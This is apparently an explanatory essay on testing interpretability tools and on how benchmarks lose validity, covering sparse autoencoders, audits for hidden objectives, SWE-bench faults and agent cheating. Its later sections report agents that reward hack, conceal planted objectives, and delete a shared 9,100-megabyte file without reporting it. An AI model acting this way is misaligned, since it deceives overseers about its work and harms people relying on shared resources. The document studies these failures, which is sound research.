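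Nanda's team had already compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on a practical task. In work from 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, including requests with a "jailbreak", wording that tricks a model into complying. They expected a classifier that used only a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would pick up real concepts, such as danger, and ignore quirks of the training data.

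Researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other collections, including jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

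Classifiers that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder also helped the researchers find a flaw in their training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless training prompts included questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the discovery too. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar flaws in data by simpler means. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that autoencoders repeatedly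 looked promising until the team made a serious effort to find a strong baseline.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. In the detection test, a method had to recognise text that contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the steering test, it had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the request and being fluent, and the researchers took the harmonic mean:

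$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{request}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't do well by making the model babble about bridges. The average results were:

| Method | Steering | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
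| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Bad labels seem to have caused much of the trouble with detection, since choosing features by how they behaved on examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917 (last two rows). But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering.

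Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later reported a more favourable result in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched autoencoder features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. Steering with these features scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA on several forums, though still below prompting.

The LoRA score isn't directly comparable because it comes from AxBench's original concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen used concepts for which they had already found a matching feature. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which they suggest is partly because the labels were simpler. Their study is better evidence about the labels. They chose features mostly by when the features were active, yet turning those features up usually made the model write about the matching topic. A final filter, which estimated each feature's effect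 on the output, made only a modest difference.

Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that prompting can be an unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow prompts. Whether it is unfair depends on the claim being tested. If a company wants its chatbot to mention baseball, the comparison is fair, because the company should use whatever works best. But a researcher who wants to know whether a feature represents baseball can learn that from steering, even if a prompt would have produced more mentions of baseball.

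### Blind audits

People also want interpretability to help them discover things they didn't know to look for, and steering is a poor test of this. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) designed a test of discovery in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three identified it.

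The team that failed could only talk to the model, whereas the other three also had its weights and training data. The data included documents that revealed the objective, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that some of the solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search. The audit shows that investigators can find a planted objective, but not how much interpretability methods helped.

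In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

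With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, so the strength of a baseline depends heavily on how much work goes into it.

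Tools that used the models' activations had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders had one of their best results on a model that opposed AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 with an autoencoder, but in 15 with the best outside tools.

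*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain a short program in which `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

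The researchers collected many such cases and asked another AI agent to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent could read the original exchange, and in some versions of the test it could also use one of three tools that read activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two were language models trained to describe activations or answer questions about them.

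None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool. The tools changed some of the agent's answers, but misled it about as often as they helped.

Part of the explanation may be that the tools showed what was present in the activations, while the agent needed information about what caused the behaviour. One tool's output explicitly described the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed behaviour. In an audit, however, knowing that a model is representing AI regulation can be enough to suggest a good question. Planted behaviours may also be easier to spot, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model. The study excluded methods that alter activations, since an agent could use them to run something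 close to the experiment instead of predicting its result. It therefore provides little evidence about the value of those methods.

### Alice, Bob and the image classifier

In 2015 users found that Google's image-recognition software was labelling photographs of black people as gorillas. Stephen Casper bases a parable on this incident in *EIS II*, part of a series on interpretability for engineers. Alice, an expert in reverse-engineering networks, finds neurons and weights that seem responsible and publishes five kinds of evidence for her hypothesis. Another researcher edits the model based on it, and the model starts labelling gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices how few black people it contains, and suggests retraining the model on more representative data, which mostly fixes the problem.

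Casper agrees with Krishnan that interpretability is a means to an end, and concludes that engineers should judge its methods by the same standard as any other way of improving a model.

This is sensible advice for an engineer, but it makes usefulness a poor measure of interpretability. A commenter on the post points out that, at least as of 2018, Google's solution was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. If the task is to prevent the offensive label, that solution succeeds completely without anyone having to learn anything about the model.

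The parable is also a weaker argument against understanding than it seems. Alice failed because her explanation was wrong, while Bob succeeded because he had a correct one, although it concerned the data rather than the neurons. We could even say that Bob understood the model's mistake better than Alice did. The parable is really a warning against assuming that an explanation is better because it describes a network's insides.

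### When usefulness and understanding come apart

A method can work even though nobody knows why. Subtracting a direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations changed its behaviour, which would be enough for a researcher who only wanted a change. But Anthropic wanted to know how the model would behave if it didn't think it was being tested. The figure of 8 per cent describes that behaviour only if the direction represents awareness of tests. If the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda's team doubt that this happened but say researchers have to check for it. Even in their leading example of partial understanding, the practical result depends on researchers being right about what the direction represents.

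Success at a task can also leave it unclear whether an explanation is true. For example, Korznikov and colleagues edited facts just as well with partly random autoencoders as with fully trained ones.

An explanation can also be correct before it helps anyone, so a lack of practical use does not show that it is wrong. One of the AuditBench models cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The autoencoder found directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. It failed because of how it used the evidence, so its failure does not show that the evidence was inaccurate.

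For the same reason, Smith and colleagues found it hard to interpret their negative result. The autoencoder may have failed to find the model's concepts, or it may have found them but "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few of them. The result was a good reason to use a linear probe for that job, but they couldn't determine from it which explanation was right.

Some researchers accept less accurate predictions in exchange for easier interpretation. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents decide to use tools, a probe on raw activations predicted those decisions better than one on autoencoder features. The researchers kept the autoencoder probe because people could inspect its features. That may be a good choice, but they would need a separate test to show that inspecting the features helps anyone.

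*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to Nanda's team, argues that judging interpretability against other methods will select for work that beats the baseline rather than work that produces understanding. This is a real danger when the task is steering or classification, but less so when the task itself requires understanding. Nanda's team recommend tasks that do, such as predicting the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from deceiving its user.

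### What a fair test needs

A fair practical test of an interpretability tool needs a strong baseline that doesn't use interpretability. The people running the baseline should have the same information about the model, apart from its internals, and should put in as much effort as the people using the tool. Otherwise the tool may do better only because less effort went into the baseline.

Researchers should also fix the task in advance. If they try an autoencoder on 20 tasks and report only the one where it won, the win may be luck. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows researchers who are exploring to pick a task after they have found something. That is fine for generating ideas, provided they confirm the result on new cases. Jørgensen and Hansen did something similar when they tuned their method on one layer and seven forums, then also tested it on another layer and four more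 forums.

Finally, the result should depend on the explanation being true. Medical researchers give some patients a placebo to separate a drug's effect from the effect of being treated, and interpretability researchers could do something similar with false explanations.

Suppose three groups of engineers study the same 50 past answers from the contract model, then predict which new clauses it will get wrong. One group also gets an explanation of the model, another gets an equally detailed explanation of a different contract model that makes different mistakes, and the third gets no explanation.

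| Invented results | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Past answers only | 70% |
| Past answers and the true explanation | 81% |
| Past answers and the swapped explanation | 79% |

The last group gained 9 points from an explanation of the wrong model, perhaps because any mention of notice periods made the engineers look at them more carefully. Only the other 2 points of the 11-point gain from the researchers' explanation could therefore depend on that explanation being true. Without the last group, the researchers would credit their explanation with all 11 points.

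The researchers still need the group with no explanation. If the swapped explanation had misled people and lowered their score to 60 per cent, people given the true explanation would have scored 21 points higher than them, but only 11 points higher than people given just the past answers.

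## Keeping a measure valid once people optimise for it

Comparing a true explanation with a swapped one would probably work well the first time researchers tried it. But if journals began to accept interpretability methods only when they produced a large gap between the two, researchers would tune their methods to widen the gap, and some might do so by putting hints about the test clauses into the true explanation. The gap would grow but become a weaker measure of whether anyone understood the model.

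This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is too strong, since many targets remain useful measures. It also does not distinguish between two problems that need different remedies.

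### Selection and exploitation

The milder problem arises even if nobody cheats. Suppose a system's score, X, is its true quality, T, plus an error, E, which might come from luck in the choice of questions:

$$X = T + E$$

We measure everything from the average, so T and E both have a mean of zero. We also assume that they are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ<sub>T</sub>² and σ<sub>E</sub>². To estimate T from X, we write T = bX + R and choose b so that the remainder, R, has no correlation with X. The right b is the covariance of T and X divided by the variance of X. The covariance is σ<sub>T</sub>², because E is independent of T, and the variance of X is σ<sub>T</sub>² + σ<sub>E</sub>². With normal distributions, no correlation means independence, so knowing X tells us nothing about R, and R averages zero. Therefore

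$$\text{expected } T \text{ given } X = x \;=\; x \cdot \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A system that we select because it scored 20 points above average should then be about 10 points better than average. We should expect it to beat the average by about 10 points on fresh questions, because its luck won't carry over.

The fraction also depends on which models we compare. Suppose T and E both have a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, but true quality, T, has a standard deviation of only 5 among the leading models. Among the leaders, the fraction is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2, so a score 20 points above their average indicates a true advantage of only 4 points.

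Under these assumptions, a higher score always indicates higher expected quality. Selection makes scores exaggerate differences in quality, but the ranking can stay the same, as it largely did for ImageNet.

Exploitation is worse, because the error depends on what people do. Suppose a team has ten weeks to improve a system. A week spent on the system itself raises both its quality and its score by 1 point, while a week spent on quirks of the test raises the score by 3 points without improving quality. A team that cares only about the score will spend all ten weeks on the quirks and gain 30 points. The formula would give an estimate of 15 points of real improvement, when there has been none. Fresh questions won't reveal this if they have the same quirks.

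### How a coding benchmark wore out

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of programming ability after OpenAI released it in August 2024. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before anyone fixed the bug. Hidden tests then check whether the model's fix works and whether it breaks anything else. To create the benchmark, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version, then discarded the bad ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the remaining problems had errors, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

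The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. Most often, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In other cases, the tests covered more than the description did. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests checked for three.

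OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. But it represents 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark, well above the earlier estimate. If no model could fairly pass any of them, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent, less than three points above the record.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that problems and solutions had appeared in the models' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the report for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one problem when given only its ID. These results show that the models were trained on some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

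Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two don't cancel out. A model that has memorised the original repair can reproduce the function name `get_annotation`, which programming skill alone wouldn't supply. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning used a memorised detail, roughly which version of the software had introduced a setting that the tests required but the report didn't. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more memorisation rather than greater skill.

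Passing the tests also didn't guarantee that a repair was good. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI-written repairs that had passed. The maintainers would not have accepted many of them.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 per cent of those tasks are broken. If only 70 per cent are sound, a model that passes 80 per cent must have passed some of the broken ones. It may have guessed what the tests checked for or remembered the answer, or the tests may have accepted an incomplete repair. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because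 some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### When a better autoencoder has worse labels

Interpretability scores can fail in a similar way even when nobody is trying to game them. Penalising feature activity when training a sparse autoencoder can cause feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that represents "starts with S" but doesn't activate on the word "short".

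Suppose the network represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, s for "starts with S" and w for the word itself. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction can rebuild the activations exactly by setting both features to 1, for a total activity of 2. But it could instead tilt the second feature to point along s + w. Since s + w has length √2, the tilted feature can rebuild the same activations on its own with an activity of about 1.41.

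| | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Features active on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Total activity | 2 | 1.41 |
| "Starts with S" active on "short" | Yes | No |

The autoencoder now scores better because it is sparser and equally accurate. But the feature labelled "starts with S" now means "starts with S, unless the word has its own feature", and the feature for "short" combines two concepts. The mistake would matter more with a feature labelled "harmful intent". A company that used this feature as an alarm could miss the kinds of harm common enough to have their own features.

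Automatic scoring of the label might not reveal the problem. The passages that activated the first feature most strongly would still be full of words beginning with S, and few of the comparison passages would happen to contain "short". A better check is to train a linear probe for the same concept. Absorption is likely where the probe responds strongly but the feature doesn't, and another active feature points partly in the probe's direction. However, training the probe requires labelled examples, which are easy to get for first letters but much harder for deception.

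### Finishing a task by cheating

AI agents can also exploit a test while they are taking it. In Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, "reward hacking" means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results for more models:

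| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A test that checked only free space would have counted the task as a success.

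Agents with the same completion score can therefore differ greatly in how many tasks they do as intended. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks, but the first cheats on 2 of those 80 and the second on 40. The first did 78 tasks as intended and the second did 40.

Claude Opus 5.5 also had a cheating rate of 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8, so small differences in the ranking mean little, though the difference between 4 and 60 per cent is too large for this uncertainty to explain. Gray Swan's category of cheating is also broad. It includes both tampering with the scoring system, which is clearly cheating, and crossing a boundary, as when the agent deleted the other team's file. Someone who wants to know whether an agent is dishonest rather than careless would need to count these separately.

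Cheating is also hard to detect. NIST, the US standards agency, used a tool to search records of past tests for cheating and had people confirm each case, but warns that the tool may have missed some. Efroni plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can reliably tell when an agent takes one. An agent that ignores the planted shortcuts may still find others.

An exploit can spread once one agent has found it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Evaluators who disqualify a cheat should therefore also remove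 it from any record that other agents can read.

### When the test takes over the word

A measure can also slowly change the meaning of a word. Researchers begin by writing "toxicity, as scored by this tool", then shorten it to "toxicity", and newcomers learn the word from papers that use the short form. Branford and Kraft describe something like this with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that uses an automatic service, Perspective API, to score hateful and toxic language. The service has known biases, but researchers came to accept its scores as the standard and built the benchmark into larger tests of whether models are responsible.

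Suppose the service gives a high score to friendly teasing in a dialect it handles badly. People who use "toxic" in the ordinary way can say that the score is wrong. If the field uses "toxic" to mean a high score, nobody can say this any more, and the field is following Bridgman's rule even though nobody proposed it. Unlike contamination, this change needn't show up as an odd result, because the standard for judging the results has changed too. Kalaitzidis audited "autonomous learning" to try to catch the same kind of change.

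Branford and Kraft are mainly concerned with who decides these meanings. The most popular benchmarks increasingly come from well-funded companies and research institutions, mostly Western ones. Other researchers can publish their own tests but have little power to get them adopted. Most popular language benchmarks test only English, so improving a model's command of a less common language brings little recognition. The public sees the scores as evidence of which model is best and has no practical way to challenge them.

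Branford and Kraft call this a structural injustice, an idea they take from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. It arises largely from ordinary, well-meant decisions, but they consider it avoidable because powerful companies, which benefit from the system, could change it. They also think it harms the science. If researchers get credit only for progress on established tests, they have little reason to study what those tests leave out.

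But shared measures also expose empty claims, including those of powerful companies. DARPA's 1987 speech test revealed the weaknesses of the most advanced AI systems of its day. Gray Swan could publish a high cheating rate for one of Google's models without first getting Google to agree about what its models are like. People who find a chatbot useless in their language can also persuade its developer more easily with a score than with a few anecdotes.

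Branford and Kraft would probably see the last example as part of the problem, since the complaint counts only once somebody has turned it into a score, and some harms are hard to score. Still, they accept that science needs some shared standards, and want people with conflicting perspectives to help set them. This is a good argument against letting companies choose the tests that certify their own products, but not against shared tests. The claim that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and exclude outsiders goes too far, since SWE-bench Verified was useful until it stopped being a good measure.

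### What the safeguards cost

Keeping test items private is the most direct protection against contamination. Gray Swan does this, and OpenAI recommends that experts write new benchmarks privately, although it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Outsiders also can't check private items for mistakes. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified found the unmentioned function name because they could read the tests.

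Private items also require trust in whoever holds them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Arranging a written agreement and an independent holder would take little work compared with writing the problems.

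Replacing the test questions also deals with the effect of selecting systems by their scores, because a system that did well on the old questions by luck would have to be lucky again. The new questions may be easier or harder, so evaluators have to run some old systems on them before comparing this year's scores with last year's.

Combining several measures works best when they fail in different ways. Suppose a system takes four tests whose errors are independent and each have the same variance as true quality. Averaging the scores divides the error variance by four, so the fraction in the formula rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. An average score 20 points above the norm then indicates an advantage of 16 points instead of 10. But if half of each test's error variance comes from a fault that all four share, the fraction is only about 0.62 and the advantage about 12 points. Even a thousand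 such tests would raise the advantage to only about 13 points.

Shared faults are easy to overlook because they produce agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes tests in which a language model plays a customer. In one study, agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer, and the simulations were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Several judges might agree perfectly about how well an agent handled such a conversation, even though no real customer would have had it.

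For sparse autoencoders, a linear probe is a useful second measure because it can be trained without rewarding sparsity. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing several kinds of autoencoder and testing features by intervention. Often, fewer than half of an autoencoder's features reappear when researchers retrain it from a different random seed. Each additional check takes computing time and attention, and researchers have to decide what to do when the checks disagree.

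Fixing the criteria in advance stops evaluators from choosing whichever threshold suits the results. Vaid, for example, registered all 17 experiments beforehand. But a criterion fixed in advance may turn out to be a bad one. A company that had promised to call its model a competent programmer at 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified would have committed itself to a score that perhaps no model could reach fairly. It could still change the criterion, provided it reported the result under the old one and explained the change. Developers can also aim for a published criterion, so this safeguard restrains them less than it restrains evaluators.

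Some measures should stay out of training. Suppose a bank trains a probe to find postcodes in its loan model's activations, then penalises the model during training whenever the probe finds them. The model might stop using postcodes, or it might store them in a form that the probe can't detect. The probe would find nothing in either case, so the bank couldn't use it to tell which had happened. If the bank keeps the probe out of training, the probe remains informative, but the bank loses a convenient way to correct the model.

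Even then, the measure can influence development if engineers use it to choose between versions. Suppose they train 20 versions and keep the one with the highest score. If quality and measurement error are independent and both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will score about 26 points above average but be only about 13 points better than average. The engineers therefore need a separate test to evaluate the winner after they choose it. That test doesn't help them improve the system, and they need a new one for the next choice.

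Periodic review takes a lot of work because people have to read the items. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers examine each of 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents can do some of this work, but they may overlook important faults. The engineers identified lax tests as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the automated review did so in 4.1 per cent. Lax tests are the fault that a model can most easily exploit. Running an agent that does nothing is a check that takes much less work. Caban cites a study in which such agents passed 38 per cent of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks.

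If the definition has become unsuitable, it needs reviewing as well as the items. After METR's study, the makers of a coding benchmark might decide that a successful repair must be one a maintainer would accept, not just one that passes the tests. They would have to pay maintainers to judge the repairs, and use both definitions for a while if they wanted to compare new scores with old ones. Including users and other affected people in the review, as Branford and Kraft want, would take longer but make it harder for one company to settle what a word means. Toxicity researchers may soon have to hold such a review anyway, because Perspective API is due to close and they will have to decide what its replacement should measure.
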